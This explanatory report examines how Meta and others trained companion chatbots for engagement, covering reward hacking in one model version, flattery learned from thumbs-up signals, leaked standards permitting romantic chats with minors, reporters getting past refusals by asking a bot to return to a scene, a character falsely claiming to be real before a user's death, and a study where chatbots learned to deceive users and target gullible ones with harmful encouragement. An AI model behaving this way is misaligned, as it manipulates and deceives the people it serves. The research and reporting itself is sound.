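Some of the changes that raised engagement surely made the characters better. Early versions often answered Hindi speakers in English, and Meta reduced such failures from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test. People would rather talk to a character that answers in their own language, so engagement is a useful measure of this improvement. Meta also cut by 58% the rate at which characters got stuck repeating themselves, and made them say "OMG" and "mind blown" less often.

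### How the replies changed

Meta also tracked the style of the replies, mostly by having another language model grade them. The paper's appendix doesn't cover the same versions for every measure.

| Measure | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, internal testers' messages | 19.6% (version 1) | 14.6% (version 15) |
| False refusals, users' messages | 48.8% (version 9) | 20.4% (version 15) |
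| Preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |
| Replies that broke the character's instructions | 26.6% (version 2) | 5.8% (version 8) |
| IFEval, a general test of following instructions | 59.2% (version 2) | 86.7% (version 14) |
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 35.4% (version 2) | 58.7% (version 14) |

The characters became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The rate of these false refusals on users' messages fell below 5% according to the paper's main text, but this contradicts the 20.4% in its appendix. The characters also became more cheerful and lectured people less.

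The improvement in rule-following concerns a character's own rules, such as its personality and tone, not Meta's safety rules. It makes characters match their creators' descriptions more closely. A character written as a loyal, funny friend will be more consistently loyal and funny, but one written as a jealous boyfriend will also be more consistently jealous, unless a safety check stops it.

The mathematics scores rose across versions, but version 14 still fell short of the Llama model that Meta had started from. On the MATH test, the original Llama scored 68.0% and version 7 scored 50.5%. Programming ability dropped more, with version 14 scoring 55.8% on a test called MBPP, against 86.0% for the original Llama. Few people ask a fictional friend to write code, so this loss matters little in practice, but it does show that the training changed much more than the model's conversational style.

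Most of the published changes in tone happened before users' behaviour could have had much influence. Figures for preachiness stop at version 6 and those for positive sentiment at version 8, but the largest gains in engagement came with versions 11, 13 and 14. A related measure, the share of replies free of preaching, continues to version 11 and reaches 95%. There are therefore no published figures for how cheerful or flattering the characters became while engagement was rising fastest.

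Meta did keep tracking the length of replies, which fell from an average of 68 tokens in version 8 to 45 in version 15. If depth counts messages sent, shorter replies alone could raise it, because the same amount of conversation would be split into more turns. But they can't explain every gain, since version 11's replies were longer than version 10's and depth still rose 18.2%.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

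In 70.7% of comparisons on users' messages, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's. This was the highest rate for any version, but when people used version 12, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth didn't change.

Nie and colleagues diagnose a familiar form of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the annotators had judged, and the reward model's scores for such replies were very unreliable. The warning sign was that the same reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time on internal testers' messages, when a real improvement should have shown up in both places.

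The team also blames an excess of emojis, although its own table shows them in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10's. In a separate experiment, the engineers deleted emojis from everything the reward model saw, so that it couldn't reward them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversations it trained on.

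After version 12, the team decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It credits this caution with the recovery that followed. But version 14 reached 68.1% on users' messages and had the best breadth result, and version 11 had done very well at 66.5%. Version 12 differed from both in the gap between its two win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for version 14 and three for version 11. The team also watches for such gaps. On this evidence, a large gap is a better warning sign than a high win rate, but the evidence includes only one failure.

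The ceiling stops the chatbot from raising its reward model scores without getting people to write more. A version that got people to write more by making it painful to stop would easily pass this check, because its scores and engagement would rise together.

### Thumbs up and the end of a chat

Nie and colleagues advise against rewarding the model directly for keeping users chatting or earning a thumbs up, which Meta could have done instead of using annotators.

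Nie and colleagues found that people tend to tap thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them, complimenting them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore learns to associate these pleasantries with approval. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 replies are the last in their conversation. Users give a thumbs up to 10% of last replies and 2% of the rest, whatever the reply contains. Half of the last replies include flattery, compared with 5% of the others. Flattering replies then get a thumbs up 6.2% of the time and plain ones 2.4%. Flattery has no effect on users' ratings in this example, but the model will still score flattering replies higher unless it can detect from the context that a chat is ending. A chatbot trained on those scores will flatter people from the start of a conversation. The researchers compare the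 problem to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Users' approval is also misleading in other ways. People rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the full answer that follows, so the predictor rates long answers above questions. Thumbs up are also more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, than in others, such as making images. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising the kind of conversation, even if it has learned nothing about the quality of the reply.

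Choosing replies by whether the user is likely to continue avoids the bias towards goodbyes, because a goodbye ends the chat, but it introduces a worse bias towards controversial and unfriendly replies. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested this signal on BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, using 3.1 million of its messages. The bot wrote 20 candidate replies and a classifier picked one. When the classifier picked the reply most likely to get an answer, controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, as labelled by a language model. Human judges liked these replies no better than the original bot's. The paper suggests that the bot was provoking people into sending one more message. When the classifier instead picked the reply most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial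 replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and judges preferred the replies to the original bot's by 9.5 points.

Jason Weston worked on both papers, so the later team knew the danger. It still used predicted continuation in choosing examples for fine-tuning, but behind safety filters and as a supplement to the annotators' judgment. That is a milder use than picking every reply a user sees. (One passage of *CharacterFlywheel* describes the reward as a blend of annotators' preferences and user signals, but the team's account of what it finally adopted keeps user signals out of reinforcement learning.)

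The main reward in Meta's training was annotators' judgment of which reply was more engaging. They can find a reply engaging because it is funny, attentive or true to the character. They can also notice that a reply is manipulative and mark it down, whereas a count of messages doesn't show whether a reply was manipulative. It would therefore be unfair to say that Meta simply trained its characters to stop people from leaving.

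The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because training on the annotators' preferences also produced replies predicted to keep users chatting. In a small study, the team found that predicted continuation and predicted thumbs up were highly correlated with the annotators' reward, and that both rose from version 7 to version 12. Regardless of the reward, Meta judged each version by days active and engagement per user. Nobody asked the annotators which reply would be better for the woman awake at one in the morning, and they don't know whether she also wrote the night before or how she will feel the next day.

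The choice of training conversations can also shift a chatbot's character. Engineers often select the messages a model handles worst, judged by low average scores. At Meta, this would have over-represented role-play and romance fourfold, because the reward model gave long conversations lower scores regardless of quality. The team noticed this and instead selected messages for which the model's replies varied most in score.

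### Safety checks and missing measures

Meta applied safety classifiers when users created or edited characters, when it sampled conversations for training, and during chats. The system rejected any new character that failed a required test, and staff reviewed doubtful cases. During chats, it blocked messages and replies that it classed as unsafe. These precautions are substantial, but they can enforce only Meta's own rules, which allowed more than many people expected.

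The paper doesn't report how often the checks failed. Its appendix lists about 30 measures across the 15 versions, including false refusals, but no rate of unsafe replies. The measures show that the characters refused fewer harmless requests, but not whether they also refused fewer harmful ones, which is the usual risk of training a model to refuse less.

The paper and its two appendices contain no measure of wellbeing, loneliness, dependence, sleep or time spent with other people, although Nie and colleagues describe the conversations as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". They cite OpenAI's research on emotional use of ChatGPT and a taxonomy of harmful behaviour by AI companions, so they knew that researchers measure such things.

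None of the published criteria for a better model would have detected harm of this kind. Version 13's results would look the same whether it had left its users lonelier or cheered them up. This doesn't mean that the characters harmed anyone. Nor does it mean that Meta never looked, since another team may have studied the question without publishing.

A seven-day test could also miss effects that take longer to appear. A one-week version of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have recorded users' early enthusiasm for the relationship-seeking AI but missed most of the later decline. Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users found that intensive use predicted lower wellbeing later only through continued heavy use, with no significant direct link. The indirect association was tiny (−0.03) and may not be causal. But if gains like Meta's persist, they would lead to lasting heavy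 use, so that is the pattern most worth checking.

Nie and colleagues also don't break down the average increases by age or by how much people already used the characters. The 19.4% average rise in depth could mean that everyone chatted a little more or that a few people chatted a great deal more.

No one seems to have published a critique of the paper in its first nine months, so its figures rest on Meta's word. However, the paper discusses version 12 at length, which a team trying to flatter itself probably would not have done.

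### Where the goal came from

Of the sources on companions, *CharacterFlywheel* documents most fully how engagement metrics guided training and how that training changed the characters' behaviour. But Nie and colleagues don't explain who chose engagement as the goal or why, and they don't relate it to advertising, so the paper doesn't show whether revenue influenced the choice of metrics.

Other Meta documents make the commercial motive plausible. The first result in Meta's *2026* (2026), a January post about how AI was "fueling our business", is that better ranking had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% in a quarter. A company that judges its feeds by engagement would naturally judge its characters the same way. But Meta may have done so as much out of habit as for commercial reasons, since it already had the tools and staff for week-long engagement tests. The paper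 also cites Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika as proof of demand for social chatbots, and a team that wanted only to match these rivals might have chosen the same goal.

Meta has described its aims for Meta AI, its general assistant, differently. In spring 2025, when version 15 was new, a former Meta engineer published part of the assistant's instructions, which included showing personality and being "edgy over prudish". In Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*, a Meta spokesperson said the instructions were meant to make conversations "enjoyable and interesting for people", not to drive engagement. That may be true of the assistant, but Meta's engineers have written that the characters were meant to drive engagement.

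Meta's researchers have since used conversations in a different way, training a model on what users say about its answers (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*). In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 27% of users' messages repeated a request with some correction or clarification, while only 1% expressed praise. The researchers had the model rewrite the faulty answer to address the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. They also summarised each user's past conversations into a profile, which a reward model used to score replies for that person.

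A complaint is a better guide to what a user wants than continued typing, and the method did improve the model's ability to follow instructions and adapt to individuals. Applied to companions, it could teach a character that one user likes to hear the truth and another can't bear jokes about her mother. It could also teach the character that a third always returns after being told that everyone else is wrong. Jin and colleagues tested the method on general requests, so the results may not carry over to people looking for a friend. In those tests, 85% of users with enough history to judge preferred a serious tone and 5% a casual one.

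In January 2026, Meta also closed its characters to teenagers while it built a special version (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*). In October it launched Waddle World, an app in which children raise a virtual pet. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, compared it to a Tamagotchi. Children returned to the original Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy, several times a day because the pet got sick if they neglected it. Meta doesn't appear to have published what it measures or rewards in Waddle World.

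## What did Meta allow its characters to say and do?

The safety checks that Nie and colleagues describe could enforce only the rules Meta had written. Those rules determined whether a character could flirt, with whom, and whether it could message a user who had stopped replying. Meta has published little about how it chose the rules, so most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, court filings and employees who spoke to reporters. Only some of that evidence records anyone's reasons for the rules, and reporters, lawyers and critics have inferred the other reasons.

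### From celebrity personas to user-made characters

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Meta was preparing chatbots with distinct personalities, and the headline said the aim was to retain users. In the article, which the NZ Herald republished, outside experts predicted that the chatbots would raise engagement and collect data on users' interests, which could help Meta target posts and ads. Meta declined to comment. Fortune (2023) made a similar case that month. Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people in 2021, and Meta had partly blamed that change for its first fall in revenue. A chatbot would give Meta information that users volunteered.

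Meta began using AI conversations to choose ads more than two years later, so this is weak evidence of what it wanted in 2023. A plain assistant would also have collected data, so data collection doesn't explain why Meta gave its AIs personalities. Zuckerberg's explanation to analysts was that people would want several AIs, such as assistants and coaches, instead of one. Competition may explain the timing, since investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion and 150 million people had used Snapchat's My AI, in which Snap was already testing sponsored links.

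The celebrity characters of 2023 were text chatbots with famous faces. Meta later paid Kristen Bell, Judi Dench, John Cena and others sums of up to seven figures to use their voices, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta assured them it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

In AI Studio, users could start from a template or write a persona from scratch, such as a grandmother who loves poodles. Users created far more characters than Meta's staff could have written, which also gave Meta far more to check. The Journal examined user-made characters that Meta had approved and was recommending as "popular", and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults.

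People familiar with the work told the Journal that Meta's product staff had nudged users towards planning holidays, talking about sport and getting help with history homework, but that users came to use the characters mainly for "companionship", often with romantic overtones. Some of the demand for romance therefore came from users, and Meta had to decide how far to serve it.

### Characters that write first

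According to the Journal's sources, Zuckerberg asked managers in autumn 2024 why characters couldn't draw on a user's profile, start a video call or message their creators unprompted, as human friends do. By July 2025, Meta was testing characters that messaged users first. Business Insider had obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping to train them under the name Project Omni. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, describes a sample message from "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character hopes the user is having a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers suggestions for the next film night.

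Meta confirmed the test and gave TechCrunch the rules. A character could follow up only within 14 days after the user started a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the character would not send another.

These limits protect people who tried a character once and lost interest more than they protect regular users. The woman who writes at one in the morning would pass the five-message threshold in a single night, and if she answered the follow-up, the published rules would not stop the character from writing again later. The threshold also seems to apply to each character separately, so someone who had chatted with ten characters could receive ten messages.

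A follow-up message can raise the metric that Meta's engineers called breadth. If it brought someone back for a second day of a test, that person counted twice as much as if they had come on only one day, however short their reply.

According to The Decoder, Alignerr's training documents gave boosting user engagement as the aim of the unprompted messages. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the documents as also promising to "provide value for users". A contractor wrote these documents and they became public through a leak, but I would give them more weight than a press statement because they describe the purpose of the work to the people doing it. Meta's spokesperson said that the messages would let people keep exploring topics of interest and have "more meaningful conversations".

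The link to revenue is less clear. Meta wouldn't tell TechCrunch how it planned to make money from the chatbots. Court documents unsealed in April 2025 show that Meta had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. But TechCrunch expected much of that to come from companies that host Meta's Llama models and share their revenue with it, so the forecast doesn't show how much Meta expected to earn from companions.

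### Who wanted looser rules

Meta's first chatbots were strict about sex, which the Journal attributes to an "all-ages, advertiser-friendly business model". In 2023, contestants at Defcon, a hacking conference, tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's were much harder to provoke than its rivals', and more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, Meta loosened its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised characters presented as minors and let minors use chatbots capable of sexual role-play.

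More direct evidence comes from New Mexico's lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended in a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The state obtained Meta employees' emails and messages, and a filing made public in January 2026 quotes them. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) gives the main passages, in which "U18" means under 18.

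| Date | Whose view | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Creating and marketing under-18 romantic characters for adults was neither advisable nor defensible |
| In reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Safety staff should push to stop adults creating such characters, which sexualise minors |
| February 2024 | Zuckerberg, as an employee relayed it | Block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and block romance between adults and under-18 characters |
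| 20 February 2024 | Zuckerberg, in a meeting summary | Be "less restrictive than proposed" and allow adults racier conversation |
| March 2024 | Two employees, writing to each other | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use |
| Date not reported | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexualised companions were unwise; sexual use might come to dominate among teenagers and provoke a backlash |

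New Mexico argued that Zuckerberg had driven Meta to reject its safety staff's advice, though he wrote none of the messages the state cited. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the documents it chose showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users shouldn't have explicit AIs and that adults shouldn't create under-18 characters for romance. The two accounts are compatible, since Zuckerberg seems to have wanted to ban explicit talk for younger teenagers but also to have looser rules for adults and fewer controls than his staff proposed. That left room for non-explicit romance with older teenagers and perhaps younger ones.

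Of the possible reasons for loosening the rules, dislike of over-cautious chatbots has the most direct evidence. It appears in both the Defcon story and the meeting summary, according to which the "narrative should be framed around" general principles of choice and non-censorship. But that wording is about how Meta should present the policy, so it is better evidence of the planned public argument than of the reason behind the policy. Refusing parents an off switch is also hard to reconcile with the principle of choice. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The published messages don't include his reason.

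The Journal's sources said that Meta loosened the limits to make its characters as engaging as possible. That motive is hard to separate from a dislike of dull chatbots, because people stop talking to dull chatbots. Meta's choice of exception also suggests that it wanted engagement. It could have dealt with needless refusals by letting its chatbots joke more or discuss awkward subjects, but it made an exception for romantic role-play, which was close to what its users already came for. This is an inference, and no published Meta document gives engagement as the reason for the exception.

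Advertising explains Meta's early strictness better than its later loosening of the rules. Meta had a reason to restrict its chatbots while start-ups filled the app stores with explicit companions, because it wanted to keep advertisers comfortable. That reason was weaker as long as Meta showed its ads outside the chats.

Fear of missing a market best explains Meta's hurry. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," Zuckerberg said in autumn 2024, according to employees familiar with his remarks. At a town hall the following January, he told staff not to repeat Meta's mistake of dismissing TikTok-style videos as insufficiently social. Both rivals had taken attention that Meta could have sold to advertisers, so the fear is connected to advertising revenue. But it is a fear of losing a whole category of product, and a manager who felt it would rush out companions before anyone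 knew whether longer chats were profitable. Jeff Horwitz, who reported both the Journal's investigation and the later Reuters stories, said in August 2025 that he still didn't know how companions would make a lot of money. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) records him describing an industry in a rush to find out which uses would make money.

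Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, told Axios (*In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots*, 2025) that AI companion companies put data collection and engagement first, with wellbeing secondary "if it's a consideration at all". Torney had no inside knowledge of Meta's decisions. The messages from Sinha, Davis and Clegg show that some senior staff did consider users' welfare but lost several of the arguments.

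### The Wall Street Journal's tests

After insiders told the Journal about these worries, its reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, beginning in January 2025. Meta AI and many user-made characters took part in sexual role-play and sometimes escalated it, including with accounts registered to 13-year-olds and with testers who gave an age under 18. Some of the user-made characters were presented as minors. The chatbots also engaged in sexual role-play when using licensed celebrity voices. One of these voices had invoked a Disney film character, and Disney demanded that Meta stop.

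Meta AI often refused at first or steered testers it took to be underage towards something innocent, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Characters also used personal details. One told a reporter in Oakland that it lived there too and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the use described was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". Because the reporters were looking for failures, their tests show what the chatbots would do but not how often ordinary users had such conversations. Meta's own testers had found much the same. One employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even when told the user was 13.

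Poor oversight is a good explanation for part of this. If Zuckerberg had asked for younger teenagers to be kept away from explicit conversations, the assistant's behaviour with 13-year-olds' accounts was a failure to carry out his instruction. But poor oversight doesn't explain why the failure lasted after staff had reported it. The Journal reports that safety staff were frustrated when the leaders of the AI product group said they were comfortable with the balance they had struck between usage and propriety. No other reporting comes closer to showing that managers knowingly traded safety for use, though the Journal was paraphrasing what unnamed people recalled.

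Citing employees and documents from the time, the Journal reported that safety staff had lobbied to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play. It said Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers, but late in 2024, after more senior executives had joined the campaign, he approved barring registered teenage accounts from user-made characters. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

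After the Journal shared its results, Meta blocked sexual role-play between its assistant and accounts registered to minors, and sharply limited explicit audio in celebrity voices. It kept romantic role-play for adults. In tests shortly before publication, the assistant still often went along with romantic scenarios when the user claimed to be underage. One sexualised character presented as a minor was still available two months after the Journal sent Meta transcripts of its chats.

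### The written standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. The examples in this table come from the Reuters article, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

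| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation, and comments on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Health, law and money | False medical information | Definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" |
| Race and other protected characteristics | Statements that demean people, such as an argument that one race is less intelligent | Other hate speech |
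| False stories about public figures | A false story with a notice that it is untrue | A false story without such a notice |
| Violent pictures | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

Horwitz explained to Hendrix that the standards marked the point at which Meta would leave the model alone instead of correcting it. The standards themselves warned that they did not describe ideal replies. They were part of the alignment target, but as a minimum standard, so something else had to determine which of the acceptable replies the model would favour.

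Annotators whom Meta had asked to pick the more engaging of two replies made much of that choice for the characters. Suppose an adult says hello and the model produces a friendly answer and a flirtatious one. If the rules allow both and annotators choose the flirtatious answer even slightly more often, training will make flirting more common. A permissive rule therefore has more effect on a model trained for engagement than on one trained to be helpful. Nie and colleagues don't report whether their annotators preferred flirtation, but Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was "fully baked in" to Meta's companions and that it was hard to have a conversation with one without it drifting toward flirtation.

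Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that such conversations should never have been allowed, and that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. He said Meta hadn't revised other passages Reuters had raised. The company declined to share the revised document.

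The passages seem unlikely to have been a mistake. The standards stated a general permission as well as examples, and they drew a line at age 13, which suggests that somebody had thought about where to put it. A contractor or junior employee could still have written some of the examples, and the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read them all. But the New Mexico messages make a mistake less likely. If staff were building romance chatbots for under-18s in March 2024, a rule that allowed romantic conversation with minors was consistent with the product plan. The messages are only two employees' description of that plan, and they don't show that anyone senior approved romance with young children.

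Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version of the standards. He also demanded to know who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. That history would show whether Meta included the permission by accident or kept it after repeated review. Meta can't easily say that nobody had warned it about the risks of chatbots for young people. Senator Ed Markey reminded the company in September 2025 that he had raised them in a letter two years earlier.

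### A death in New Jersey

On the day Reuters reported on the standards, it also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey. His mental function had declined after a stroke, and he had begun getting lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. He told it about the stroke and said that he was confused. The character flirted with him, assured him that it was real, suggested meeting and gave him an address in New York. His family spent a day in March 2025 trying to keep him at home and called the police, but he left that evening to visit it, fell on the way and died of his injuries.

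The user's fall could have had many causes, and Meta did display a notice that its AI's answers might be inaccurate or inappropriate. But Meta created Billie itself and the user was an adult, so the character's behaviour can't be explained by a careless amateur author or a failed age check. The sources don't show that anyone trained Billie to invite people to visit. A model told to play a warm, flirtatious person will readily claim to be a real person unless its developer trains it to admit it is an AI, and that claim also keeps the fantasy going. Engagement may have been a reason to make Billie flirt, but the false address looks more like a failure to foresee where flirting would lead.

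### Teenagers' access

Later in August 2025, Meta announced interim rules for teenagers. It would train its AIs to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing subjects such as self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with them, and would limit teenagers to a selected group of characters. Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokesperson, acknowledged that the chatbots had discussed these subjects with teenagers in ways Meta then considered appropriate. The company now saw that as a mistake, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*.

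In October, Meta promised the kind of parental controls that the employees said Zuckerberg had rejected in 2024. Parents would be able to turn off private chats with characters, block particular characters and see what their children were discussing, but not read the full conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant.

On January 23, 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to all its existing characters worldwide. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* explains that the suspension covered teenage accounts and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. They could still use the assistant. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that Meta planned to bring the characters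 back in a version limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

Meta's stated reason was that it was rebuilding the characters for both adults and teenagers and didn't want to build the parental controls twice, spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge. That explains why it delayed the controls, but Meta could have left the characters open to teenagers in the meantime, as it had for years. The New Mexico trial was due to begin the following month, and the filing with the employees' messages became public three days after the announcement. Legal and public pressure is therefore a likely reason for the timing, although no published document confirms it. Meta can't have done it to increase engagement, since the suspension ended all of teenagers' use of the characters. That loss may have been small for a company whose main business lay elsewhere and whose assistant teenagers could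 still use.

As of early December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have restored teenagers' access to its characters. Its announcements since January have concerned the assistant. In April it began showing parents the topics their children raised with AI in its main apps, and in July it promised alerts when a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). On October 5 it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Parents there can see a week's topics and choose a more restrictive setting than the default, which Meta describes as suitable for ages 13 and over. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the state has also secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors.

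Nearly all of these changes protect minors. After Wongbandue's death, Robert Mahari warned in Tech Policy Press that focusing on age limits could leave vulnerable adults, including lonely ones, with few safeguards. Vogel said the rebuilt characters would be for adults too, but Meta doesn't seem to have said whether they will still flirt or how they will answer when someone asks if they are real.

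## What behaviours appear when chatbots are optimised for engagement or approval?

Chai Research, a start-up whose app offers AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, was using its customers' behaviour to choose its chatbots' replies three years before Meta described how it trained its characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (small by today's standards), on novels because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. Each time a user wrote, the model produced four candidate replies and a separate reward model picked the one to send.

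The reward model learned from records of earlier users' behaviour. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both. The researchers gave each version to its own group of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

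| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users disliked did more to bring them back than choosing replies that prolonged the chat. A company would have released the first of the three versions if it judged them by conversation length, and the third if it judged them by retention. "Engagement" can therefore mean quite different training targets, even within one small company.

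The paper's headline figure, conversations up to 70% longer, comes from two changes to the method. Training the reward model on more data lengthened conversations by 51%. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four added about 14% more, but it also quadrupled Chai's computing cost per reply, the *c* in the earlier formula.

Irvine and colleagues don't describe how the replies changed, so it is unclear whether the chatbot became funnier, more flattering or more sexual. The paper is also a draft, with the letter X in place of some results. It is good evidence that optimising for user signals can make people talk longer and return more often, but it was other researchers who studied what a chatbot might do to get those signals.

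### When users approve of bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, and repeated this until its ratings stopped rising.

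In each of the four settings tested, the chatbot found a harmful way to please users. It encouraged users who confided a temptation to take drugs or steal, because they wanted encouragement. When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. In the fourth setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

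Most people wouldn't approve of a chatbot encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers made only some users in the therapy-like setting "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement would win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them from what they had written about themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

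A hypothetical example shows why training teaches a chatbot to give harmful encouragement only to gameable users. Suppose ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while gameable users approve of sound advice 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that always gives sound advice wins approval in 78.8% of conversations, and one that always gives harmful encouragement wins it in 11.6%. A chatbot that gives harmful encouragement only to gameable users wins it in 80.2%. That is only 1.4 percentage points better than always giving sound advice, but training still rewards the improvement. A reviewer reading conversations at random would have to read about 50 to find a harmful one.

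The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, since the trained chatbot scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead began talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training still rewarded it for hiding the error. Letting the chatbot reason before answering did not help either. In its written reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful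 advice as being for the user's own good.

No real people took part in the study. The researchers wrote the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent, though they report that the result holds without such explicit labels. The basic experiment also rewarded only approval, whereas real companies combine it with other rewards. The study shows that a developer could produce such targeting without intending to, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots. Conversations with companion chatbots contain plenty of the cues that make it possible, such as a woman writing at one in the morning that she talks to nobody else.

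Simulated users also make it possible to reward a chatbot for how a whole conversation turns out. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had a chatbot try several replies at each point, continued the conversation from each one with a simulated user, and trained the chatbot to prefer the replies that led to better endings. The same method trained one chatbot for emotional support, where "engagement" meant that the user had fully expressed their troubles, and another for charity appeals, where it meant how much of a possible $2 the user gave. The technique would remove a limit on training like Meta's, which scored its characters one reply at a time.

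### Hearts and thumbs up from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general assistant on the approval of real users. People using Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used it alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety.

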